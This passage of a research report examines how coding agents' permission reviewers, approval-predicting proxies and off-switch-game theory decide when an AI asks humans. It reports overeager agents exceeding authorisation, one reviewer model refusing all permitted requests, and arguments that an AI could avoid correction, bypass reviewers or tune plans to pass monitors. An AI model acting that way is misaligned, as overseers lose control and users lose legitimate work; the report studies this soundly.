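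Even with the short description, these volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The two groups reviewed different requests under different conditions. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them a reason to keep looking, and they each made only a dozen decisions, so they had little time to tire. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to the engineer's situation.

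Another way to reduce the burden is to let people write their own rules in advance. Yan (2026) compared this with two alternatives in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Each person supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

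One group approved or denied every action. Another had a language model that let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The last group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Person approves each action | Model screens first | Person writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
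| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them later, and then they usually said yes. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling highly in control.

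The approval rates are not directly comparable, because anyone who chose "never" for a category was no longer prompted about it. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the rule-writers' lower blocking rate remained statistically significant only against the group that approved every action. Participants' choices in the simulated day also had no real consequences.

In the group with a screening model, the model escalated all seven unrequested actions, so a participant approved every one that went ahead. Whether those approvals were human failures depends on whether an action is bad whenever it goes beyond the request, or only when the person would regret it. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and they may have been glad of the help.

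### How auto mode decides

Deployed automatic reviewers have to make the same judgement about what a person wants, usually without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer, a classifier. Claude Code first allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files. It then allows edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. The classifier reviews most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

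The two-line edit that reruns failed tests would therefore never reach the classifier. Auto mode mainly judges whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised, and leaves code quality to other reviewers. OpenAI checks code quality with a separate automatic reviewer that it runs on every internal pull request, much as Anthropic does with Claude.

The classifier is a language model with written instructions. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposed. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes command output, because a file or web page might contain hostile text. In the company's tests, adding this material made the classifier worse at spotting actions that exceeded the user's request.

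The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. They also cover changing the agent's own permission settings, which matters for an agent that maintains its own configuration. A few exceptions allow actions that would otherwise be blocked. Under further instructions about the user's intent, anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

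The decision has two stages. A fast check gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had been *overeager*, meaning it tried to help but did something dangerous the user had not authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
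|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The classifier then blocks one harmless action in 250 and misses about nine of the 52 overeager actions. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook signs of consent for consent. The user might have made a general request that did not mention the dangerous step, or approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concludes that auto mode is better than having no checks but may be worse for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it advises against replacing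 careful human review of critical systems with auto mode.

A blocked action usually isn't shown to a person either. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative, and Claude Code prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained a block.

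Anthropic's published results came from a version of the classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the classifier has changed since then. Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to strengthen it against artificial attacks, and the share of these attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were a different kind of case, this doesn't show whether the 17% miss rate on the 52 overeager actions has improved.

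Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team subscriptions on 14 August 2026, while Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the default for large organisations. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Users can still write rules that force an approval prompt, and no mode automatically approves deleting certain critical folders.

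### How Auto-review decides

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex runs the agent in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. The agent acts freely inside the sandbox. When it tries to do something outside, a second Codex agent, which OpenAI calls Auto-review, decides in place of the user whether to allow it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

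Auto-review approved 99% of what it examined, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. A high approval rate proves neither inattention nor good judgement, so OpenAI also tested Auto-review on artificial cases, where it denied 90.3% of the overeager actions. That result isn't comparable with the 83% that Anthropic's classifier caught, because each company used its own cases and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

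To find out whether Auto-review gets in the way of normal work, OpenAI measured how often it accepted actions that users had approved. This assumes the users were right. If a user had approved a bad action without checking it, a correct denial would count against Auto-review.

According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its actions and their results, and the exact request. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does. OpenAI gives its reviewer material that Anthropic deliberately withholds from its own. The extra evidence can show who owns a file or what a command will affect, but it also means the agent's own account of events could influence the decision.

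After a denial, the system tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. OpenAI says that Auto-review does not guarantee security, that testers found cases in which it approved things it should not have, and that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues write that it should not count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions, since such a model could make a request that looks harmless.

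Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison, in which an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious instructions in web pages and other material could make the agents do harm. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so the result is better evidence about the agents than about their reviewers. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

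### When the user never said what was allowed

An independent study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results for both products. It tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files, each with a reference answer listing what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's automatic reviewer approved 54% of the actions that fell outside the permitted scope, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

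The automatic reviewers also blocked many permitted actions. Claude Code's reviewer stopped 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, and the difference was too small to rule out chance. The same was true of the other two products.

Most of the mistakes had a simple cause. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and the reference answer permits deleting only the user's own. Nothing in the request mentions ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

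| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ from the original runs because the reviewers don't always give the same answer. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. With the limits stated, the agents also behaved better, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

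A stronger model didn't make up for the missing sentence. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer with Claude Opus 5.5, the misses fell from 10 to 1. But Opus refused every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134. Showing the reviewer the results of earlier commands reduced misses overall only when the limits were explicit. In a common test across nine models, it then cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, a command that cancels a job may contain only the job's number, so a reviewer given the rule "only Alex's jobs" still has to find out whose job it is.

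Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions even though it had rated them as poorly authorised, usually because the possible damage seemed small or reversible.

The benchmark uses deliberately ambiguous requests, so these rates are probably worse than in normal use. The added sentences also came from the reference answers, and real users would write less complete ones. Yang and colleagues did not test how people would have done on the same actions. Still, the gap between this study and the 89% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that a classifier can recognise a dangerous command from its text and general rules, but has much more trouble with a harmless-looking command that the user would have refused for a reason they never mentioned.

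### A written policy is different from a model of the reviewer

Auto mode and Auto-review apply a written policy and infer from the current session what the user wants. They are not approval proxies because, unlike Hedwig's developers, neither company fits its reviewer to one person's past decisions. Users or organisations that want different rules write them down. For example, Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. OpenAI lets organisations replace part of Auto-review's policy with their own text.

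This difference explains how the classifier could do so much better than the testers. Its instructions describe what is dangerous, and it can follow them however carelessly people review commands. A proxy that predicted the testers' decisions perfectly would have approved 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

But a written policy contains only what somebody thought to write. If the engineer has twice rejected deletions of a colleague's files, a proxy trained on her log might learn the ownership rule that was missing from the requests in Yang and colleagues' tests. It might just as easily learn that she approves everything after four in the afternoon. Auto mode already has a small version of this problem when it treats one earlier approval as permission for the next action.

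The two kinds of reviewer also differ in what happens when the human disagrees. If the engineer overrules a proxy, it learns from her decision as a new example, and its predictions move closer to her judgments. If a Codex user overrules Auto-review, the user gets one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again. OpenAI notes that the reviewer takes the user's approval into account but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

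## When would a system that predicts its reviewer stop asking, and would that be safe?

For each change, the coding agent has to decide whether to interrupt the engineer. If its developers built it to weigh the benefit of asking against the time it takes, it will ask only when her answer is likely to be worth more than that time. The better it predicts her answers, the less often it will ask. AI safety researchers have disagreed since at least 2015 about whether such a system could safely stop asking.

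### What a question is worth

Suppose a change has a chance h of being harmful, and the harm would cost L. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is h·L. If it asks, the engineer stops a share s of the harmful changes, where s is her catch rate, and the expected loss falls by h·s·L. But the question also costs c, in her time and in delay. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

h · s · L > c

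Let L be 1,000 and c be 5, in any common unit. The agent should consult a perfect reviewer whenever the chance of harm is above 0.5%. The threshold is higher for reviewers with the catch rates measured in the experiments on permission prompts:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Ask when the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.5% |
| Volunteers shown a short description | 45% | 1.1% |
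| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about 10% |

So the less carefully the engineer reviews, the fewer questions she will get from an agent that weighs the benefit of asking against her time. This makes sense for any single change, but her catch rate also depends on how many questions she gets. If trivial requests wear her out, each one makes her less likely to catch problems in the serious ones, so the burden of asking is greater than the minute it takes her to answer.

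The rule also leaves out sound changes that she wrongly rejects. If she rejects 2% of sound changes and each would have been worth 100, asking loses about 2 more per question on average, and the threshold for an otherwise perfect reviewer rises from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

An approval proxy does not supply h. It estimates the chance that the engineer will reject the change, which combines the harmful changes she catches with the sound ones she turns down. If f is the share of sound changes she rejects, then

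P(reject) = h·s + (1 − h)·f

Suppose the proxy predicts a 5% chance that the reviewer will reject a change, and she rejects 3% of harmless changes (f). The chance that the change is harmful is about 2% if her catch rate is 90%, but about 19% if it is 13.6%. The developers can't tell from her decisions alone which catch rate is right, so they would need independent evidence, such as records of which approved changes later caused trouble.

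The proxy does limit how much asking can help, because the chance that a change is harmful *and* she catches it cannot exceed the chance that she rejects it. If an accurate proxy gives rejection a probability of 0.1%, asking can save at most 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. That is less than the penalty of 5 for interrupting her, so the agent would be right not to ask.

But rejection can be unlikely either because the change is safe or because the reviewer would miss the problem, as she would with the edit that reruns failed tests. Asking for a few minutes of her time achieves nothing in that case, and a rule that compares only a quick question with no question leaves out the option of giving her two days with the logs.

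### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument that an AI system has reason to let people overrule it. The paper describes a robot that could take an action but does not know u, the action's value to a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's only objective is the human's benefit. For the coding agent, the three options would be merging a change without review, dropping it, or submitting it for review.

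Acting at once is worth E[u], the average of the possible values of u weighted by their probabilities. If the human knows u and approves the action only when it benefits her, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)], because she blocks every harmful action and a blocked action is worth 0. Waiting is then always worth at least as much as acting at once.

Suppose the action is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad:

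| Chance that it is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.02 |

The gain is the chance of harm times the size of that harm, which is the left side of the earlier rule when the reviewer catches everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is positive whenever good and bad outcomes are both possible, even if the robot is very confident.

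However, the game has no penalty for waiting. If each question lowers the payoff by 0.05, the more confident robot will stop asking, even though the human is a perfect judge and the robot's only objective is to serve her interests. The coding agent's developers could keep it asking by removing any penalty for questions, but then it would ask about every spelling correction.

The result also requires the human's decision to depend on whether the action is good. If the robot models her as approving a fixed share of proposals at random, waiting never beats the better of the other two options, because her decision then carries no information about the action's value.

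### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers are somewhere between perfect and random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent them with the same logistic curve that the approval predictor used:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

When β is near 0, the human almost never errs. A larger β makes her decisions more random, especially when little is at stake. For the action with a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20, acting at once is worth 7 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 7.89 when β = 5 but only 6.34 when β = 10, so in the second case the robot should go ahead without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

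They also derive a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to approve as the action gets better. Waiting is worth more when the robot is uncertain and the human responds to quality, and less when the robot already has a strong view and the human would often overrule it.

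The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p)/β, where p is the engineer's probability of approval. The slope is 0.25/β when p is 50%, but only about 0.03/β when p is 97%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a completely predictable human gives the robot less reason to wait. An engineer who approves nearly everything is also highly predictable, whether she does so because the proposals are good or because she pays poor attention.

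Developers could make the agent less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A coding agent has many, since it could write almost any edit. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a later version of the game and concludes that if the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. A proxy that outputs "approve" without a probability cannot represent that uncertainty.

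*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a simple case in which even a small reviewer error rate makes asking worse than simply acting. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking her first is worth 40.5 if she always knows and states her true preference. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%.

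Wrong rejections, where Alice turns down a hotel she would have liked, account for 40.5 of the 41 units in the formula. Wrong approvals account for the other 0.5, because the assistant would have booked the hotel anyway. A reviewer who approves everything therefore makes asking useless but not harmful, apart from the burden of asking. The system has a stronger reason to bypass a reviewer who, by its estimate, says no too often, and that estimate could be wrong.

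Neth also distinguishes between learning from Alice's answer and deferring to it. With ε at 2%, the assistant loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Unless the engineer's decision is binding, a system could keep asking for her approval and still merge the changes she rejects.

Neth accepts that a system should sometimes overrule a mistaken human if it starts from reasonable beliefs about that human's preferences. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying those preferences correctly. Once the human can err, designers have to specify the system's starting beliefs correctly instead, which may be just as hard. In one of Neth's examples, a system confidently carries out a plan to stop climate change without asking, and the plan permanently turns the sky orange.

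The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that the system maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs exactly by the rules of probability. Such exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth argues that uncertainty about human preferences does not guarantee deference, though none of this makes deference unlikely in ordinary cases.

### When there is nothing left to learn

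Another limitation of the game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, use those sources, and then decide for itself. An agent with the engineer's messages and several years of her past decisions has many such sources.

A system that defers to people only because it can learn from them will stop deferring once it has gathered all the evidence it expects to get. If it can foresee that moment, it also has a reason to avoid correction now, so that it can act on its final estimate later. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

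*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI should conclude that people don't want blue paperclips. If it guesses between the other two theories, it has only an even chance of being right, so it may do better to let people switch it off and pursue what they want themselves. But by its own estimate, it would do better still to resist, find out which of the two people prefer, and make that, when in fact people want none of the three.

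An approval proxy could fail less dramatically. Suppose the agent's model of the engineer includes her preferences about speed, style and testing, but cannot represent her wish to be able to read the agent's logs later. The agent observes her decisions until new ones barely change its estimates. If she then rejects an edit that reduces logging, the agent can only interpret the rejection as a mistake. By Neth's calculation, a system that expects mistaken rejections has a reason not to ask for approval.

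Stuart Russell, who co-created the off-switch game and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, disputes the MIRI argument. The game belongs to a family called *assistance games*, in which a system tries to satisfy human preferences that it has to infer. He argues that such a system should never become certain of something false unless its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. As long as it remains uncertain, it will act cautiously, observe more and ask permission.

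Russell also points out that "keep observing" is itself an action the system can propose. Unless the system is already certain what people would answer, it would ask them about continuing to observe too, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. If the system's initial beliefs exclude people's exact preferences but include a match that is only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone.

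Yudkowsky answers that the system stops asking when it expects no further evidence to be worth the trouble of getting, even if it is still uncertain. It then acts on the average of the possibilities it still considers. He expects that average to be far from what people want under any learning rule anyone can currently write down. People would need to correct the system only if the rule contained an error, and in that case the system would not let them fix it.

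According to the 2022 article, the disagreement is about whether the system could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence can correct. Current approval proxies clearly can. Hedwig, for example, uses only 13 features, so it cannot represent a preference that depends on a fourteenth, however many decisions the developer makes. A much more capable system might notice that its model is missing something, as Russell expects. But a current proxy also doesn't plan to avoid correction, so for now the likely result of a wrong model is that the engineer never sees a change she should have seen.

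### Acting on approval from the start

In these arguments, the system pursues the human's benefit and treats her approval as evidence of it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed dropping benefit as a separate goal. In *Approval directed agents*, he describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In this report's terms, Arthur acts on predicted *considered* approval.

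Arthur could predict the rating Hugh would give after several hours with good advice, even for decisions that take a fraction of a second. Hugh doesn't have to do the rating himself, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Christiano also proposes that Arthur use predicted approval to choose its internal steps, such as which calculation to run next, so that no part of it searches for actions that Hugh would mistakenly rate highly.

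Christiano argues that such an agent would "fail gracefully". If Hugh gave careless ratings, Arthur would work carelessly, but it would not pursue a distorted version of Hugh's goals. People would soon notice the problem, unless Hugh had approved actions that concealed it. An agent with the wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide that goal.

This is an advantage over a badly specified goal, but the exception matters in the running example. The edit that reruns failed tests hides a fault, and the engineer approves it without meaning to hide anything.

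How Hugh rates actions also affects how much risk Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur is about to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it is safe. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and the others 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests giving very bad ratings to disasters and small penalties for excessive caution. If Hugh gives −1,000 for crossing a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of about −9 and the detour about 0.9, so Arthur takes the detour.

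A log of approvals and rejections, like Hugh's ratings of 1 and 0, doesn't record how bad a rejected action would have been. Rejecting a clumsy variable name counts the same as rejecting a command that would erase a database. An agent trained only on such a log may choose the change most likely to be approved, even when its rare failures do great damage. The agent's developers therefore have to get L from another source.

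Christiano also recommends that, in high-stakes settings, Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult him even when Arthur correctly knows what he wants. Arthur will then also consult him when it wrongly believes it knows. A rule of asking only when confidence is low would miss those cases, because it relies on Arthur to recognise its own mistakes.

### The human in the counterfactual loop

Christiano turned this into a procedure in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%. It passes the case to a person only on heads, and the person's answer may arrive long after the decision. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would answer if the coin came up heads. The loop is "counterfactual" because the system follows what the person would have said, usually without asking.

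An agent that proposes 1,000 changes a month and asks about 0.001% of them would consult the engineer about once every eight years. The design suits much larger volumes. Of the billion actions that Anthropic screens in a month, it would send 10,000 to people. If each took ten minutes, reviewing them would be full-time work for about ten people, and each case could get far more attention than a permission prompt gets now.

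Christiano gives two reasons for not reducing the probability to zero. The reviewer has to stay in practice, although one person can do that while overseeing thousands of machines. The system also needs data about the reviewer. A weak system may have to ask often, but a capable one may need very little data, just as a person who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them.

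Random selection also has a technical advantage, which Christiano explains in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A system's performance in training can be misleading because training data often differ from the cases it meets later. With random selection, any case might become a training case, and a coin flip determines whether it does only after the system has made its choice. If the system can't predict the flip, the cases people check can't differ noticeably from the ones they don't, so a system that performs well on the checked cases should perform about as well on the rest.

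Many current systems choose their questions differently. Hedwig interrupts the developer when its approval score is low. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016), a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Christiano himself recommends asking about the decisions where feedback would most reduce uncertainty. His example is a phone that notifies its owner of an event during a call for the first time. The phone can't tell whether the notification was welcome, so it sends the case to a human evaluator. This approach, called *active learning*, needs fewer answers than random selection, but it can miss cases where the system is confident and wrong. A gate could use both methods, and TeaParty's proxy comes close, since it also escalates some cases at random.

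In the counterfactual loop, though, consulting the person doesn't stop the agent from acting. If the coin selects a change that deletes the company's backups, the engineer can object only after the agent has acted on its prediction. Her answer can improve later predictions, which is valuable for frequent, reversible decisions. For rare and irreversible ones, the agent has to wait for a binding answer, as in the off-switch game. The guarantee also concerns typical performance, and if a few decisions among a billion were disastrous, the coin would probably never select them for review.

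Christiano claims that, with a strong predictor, any failure would be either a prediction error or a mistake the human would also have made. A weak predictor would make more errors, but they would be mistakes about the human's preferences rather than the result of rival preferences. In some settings, even a weak predictor might do better than a rushed human, because it can try to predict what she would say after hours of thought. He proposes testing this by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate about it at length, and checking whether the machine or a person deciding on the spot better predicts their conclusion.

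He also concedes that a system determined to cut people out could do so under any form of oversight. The predictor is one more part that can fail, along with the communication channel and the person's understanding. Kumar reports that his research project listed harm from wrong predictions of the operator as a problem it had to solve.

### The exchange of December 2015

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the idea on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. Yudkowsky favoured first building a *genie*, an AI that carries out short-term tasks, tries to avoid side effects and lets people check its plans. Christiano described how to turn any genie that is safe with human involvement into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the genie would consult a human, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability. Otherwise, it predicts the human's answer and acts as if it had received it.

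Christiano made two claims about this conversion:

- **The weak claim.** The pseudo-genie will not fail catastrophically unless it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would also have failed catastrophically.
- **The strong claim.** If the human behaves sensibly, even an ordinary misprediction will not cause a catastrophe. The prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong, or the original genie would have to fail.

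Yudkowsky (2015) largely accepted the weak claim, with conditions. One is that the human must respond to the hundredth question the same way whether or not she has seen the previous 99. The engineer might not meet this condition. If she had read 99 changes that each removed a little logging, she would probably object to the next one, but it would look harmless if it were the only one she saw. A proxy trained on isolated cases would then predict her answers to those cases correctly and still miss the objection she would have raised if she had reviewed every change.

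He also doubted that the genies worth building could predict people reliably at the most critical moments. A prediction would have to be "really actually accurate", not just reasonable given the data. He illustrated the difference with ten barrels that a human can look inside but the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls. The mistake looks absurd to the human, but nothing in the AI's data indicated that the tenth barrel was different.

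Yudkowsky meant the barrels to stand for aspects of human values that earlier answers don't determine. The unstated limits in Yang and colleagues' tests of automatic reviewers were a simpler version of the problem. Adding one sentence mostly solved it in those tests, but whoever wrote that sentence already knew the answer.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a human would object in only one round out of 100. The most likely response in any given round is no objection, so predicting "no objection" is reasonable each time. But a system that predicts this in all 100 rounds will never receive an objection, and that might be catastrophic. If a real human has an independent 1% chance of objecting in each round, the probability of at least one objection is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

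He expected Christiano to reply that a human who had not objected before the last round would almost certainly object then, so predicting silence would be an obvious error. But he wrote that there may be no last round, only a gradual decline over a million rounds.

An approval gate with a cut-off can approve changes that its reviewer would have rejected. If an engineer has a 3% chance of rejecting each of 1,000 changes, she will reject about 30, but a gate that approves every change with a predicted approval chance above 95% will approve them all. Its developers could have it reject or escalate a random 3%, which would produce about the right number of objections, but probably not to the changes she would have rejected.

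Christiano argued that most prediction errors would be harmless. The catastrophe that worried both of them was a capable system pursuing goals that people don't share. As long as the system is still trying to do what people want, misjudging what someone wants doesn't usually lead to that. The result is a regrettable action, much like any other mistake, and the system still cares how people react to it. In *Act based agents*, he notes that even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough to know that they would not approve of being killed.

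He also suggested handling rare objections with a classifier that looks for instructions a human would have even a 1% chance of objecting to vigorously. He thought it would find most of the instructions that people would strongly oppose. The engineer's gate could use a similar rule, with a very low cut-off for serious objections and a higher one for matters of taste. That would address much of the problem in Yudkowsky's example, provided that the classifier can learn to recognise serious objections from very few examples.

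Christiano further argued that actually consulting people adds little safety for the effort it takes. A genie told to do no harm still has to predict what people count as harm. If people must take part in every medium-term decision, and also need advice from other AI systems that themselves consult people, the demand for human time can grow exponentially. Yudkowsky thought that a rule such as "avoid unnecessary effects and report the large ones" might be far easier to learn than everything people value. He suggested that a cautious genie could make a burrito without predicting what humans would conclude about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society.

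Yudkowsky worried that a system that searches hard for proposals might find one that the human would approve by mistake. Better prediction does not address this, because the system would be predicting her "yes" correctly. The weak claim covers this case, since the original genie might have obtained the same approval. But the engineer can read only 1,000 proposals a month, while the agent can test millions on a model of her approvals. Christiano agreed that something could go wrong if the system optimised its plans to get past the classifier, and thought a well-designed system should never do that. Developers in 2026 do select and train AI systems for predicted approval, and the next section covers the measured effects.

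Researchers can test several of these disagreements by measuring how accurately a system predicts people, how much harm its errors do, and whether people answer differently after seeing the preceding cases. The evidence so far partly supports both men. Wu and colleagues' predictor of data permissions was cautious with financial data, which fits Christiano's view that general knowledge prevents many of the worst errors. But it was less reliable where refusal seemed to depend on the individual. Both men were discussing more capable systems than this one.

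Other parts of the dispute are harder to settle by experiment. Whether a prediction is "obviously and badly wrong" depends on whose knowledge counts. Testing a system in some situations also cannot show how it will behave in untested ones, and Yudkowsky was most worried about situations that a system first meets when the stakes are already high.

### Does a predictable committee still need to meet?

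Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended part of Christiano's idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He doubts the training methods Christiano proposed (the "IDA" of the title), but he thinks acting on the approval of an imagined person could help prevent manipulation. A system that tries to maximise the approval it will receive has a reason to deceive its reviewer, whereas one that judges each plan by what the reviewer would think of it *now* gives a low score to a plan to deceive her.

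Byrnes compares this to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, and he would enjoy the praise. But he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, which makes him less likely to go through with it.

Byrnes leaves two problems open. First, nobody can inspect the billions of plans that a powerful system might consider, so the system needs a learned substitute for the reviewer, and the substitute may come to differ from her. Second, because the substitute models her present opinions, it has no sound basis for judging a technique she has never heard of. A commenter on the post added that if the imagined approval diverges from what is good, no feedback corrects it.

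An earlier exchange considers a substitute that never diverges from what it replaces. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) argued in *Human-AI complementarity* that AI systems will probably always need human input to confirm that they act in accordance with human values. A commenter named Charlie disagreed, and Sophie Bridgers replied that an action no human would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, cannot be in line with human values. Charlie agreed that people are the source of information about their values, but thought that because people are inconsistent, an AI should learn a notion of their values that allows for this, instead of relying on efforts to make their judgments more accurate.

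Charlie then argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, and that a capable enough AI could predict it. If the prediction is accurate, the committee does not need to meet. Charlie added that a committee in the physical world is easier to manipulate than a prediction built into the AI's decision-making.

Bridgers asked in reply how anyone would know that the AI's predictions were accurate. People would have to check them, and could take part less often if the predictions proved accurate. They could not stop altogether, because values change and the system might drift or behave differently once in use.

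This seems to me the weak point in Charlie's argument.

The conclusion depends on the prediction being accurate, and only real meetings can provide evidence of that. A good record of predictions would justify fewer meetings, as in Christiano's loop, but it would be weak evidence of how the committee would judge proposals unlike any it had considered. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that combining human and AI ratings worked better than either alone, so the people were contributing something that the AI's ratings lacked. An AI that predicted those people perfectly could contribute this too, but it would first need enough of their actual answers to learn what it was.

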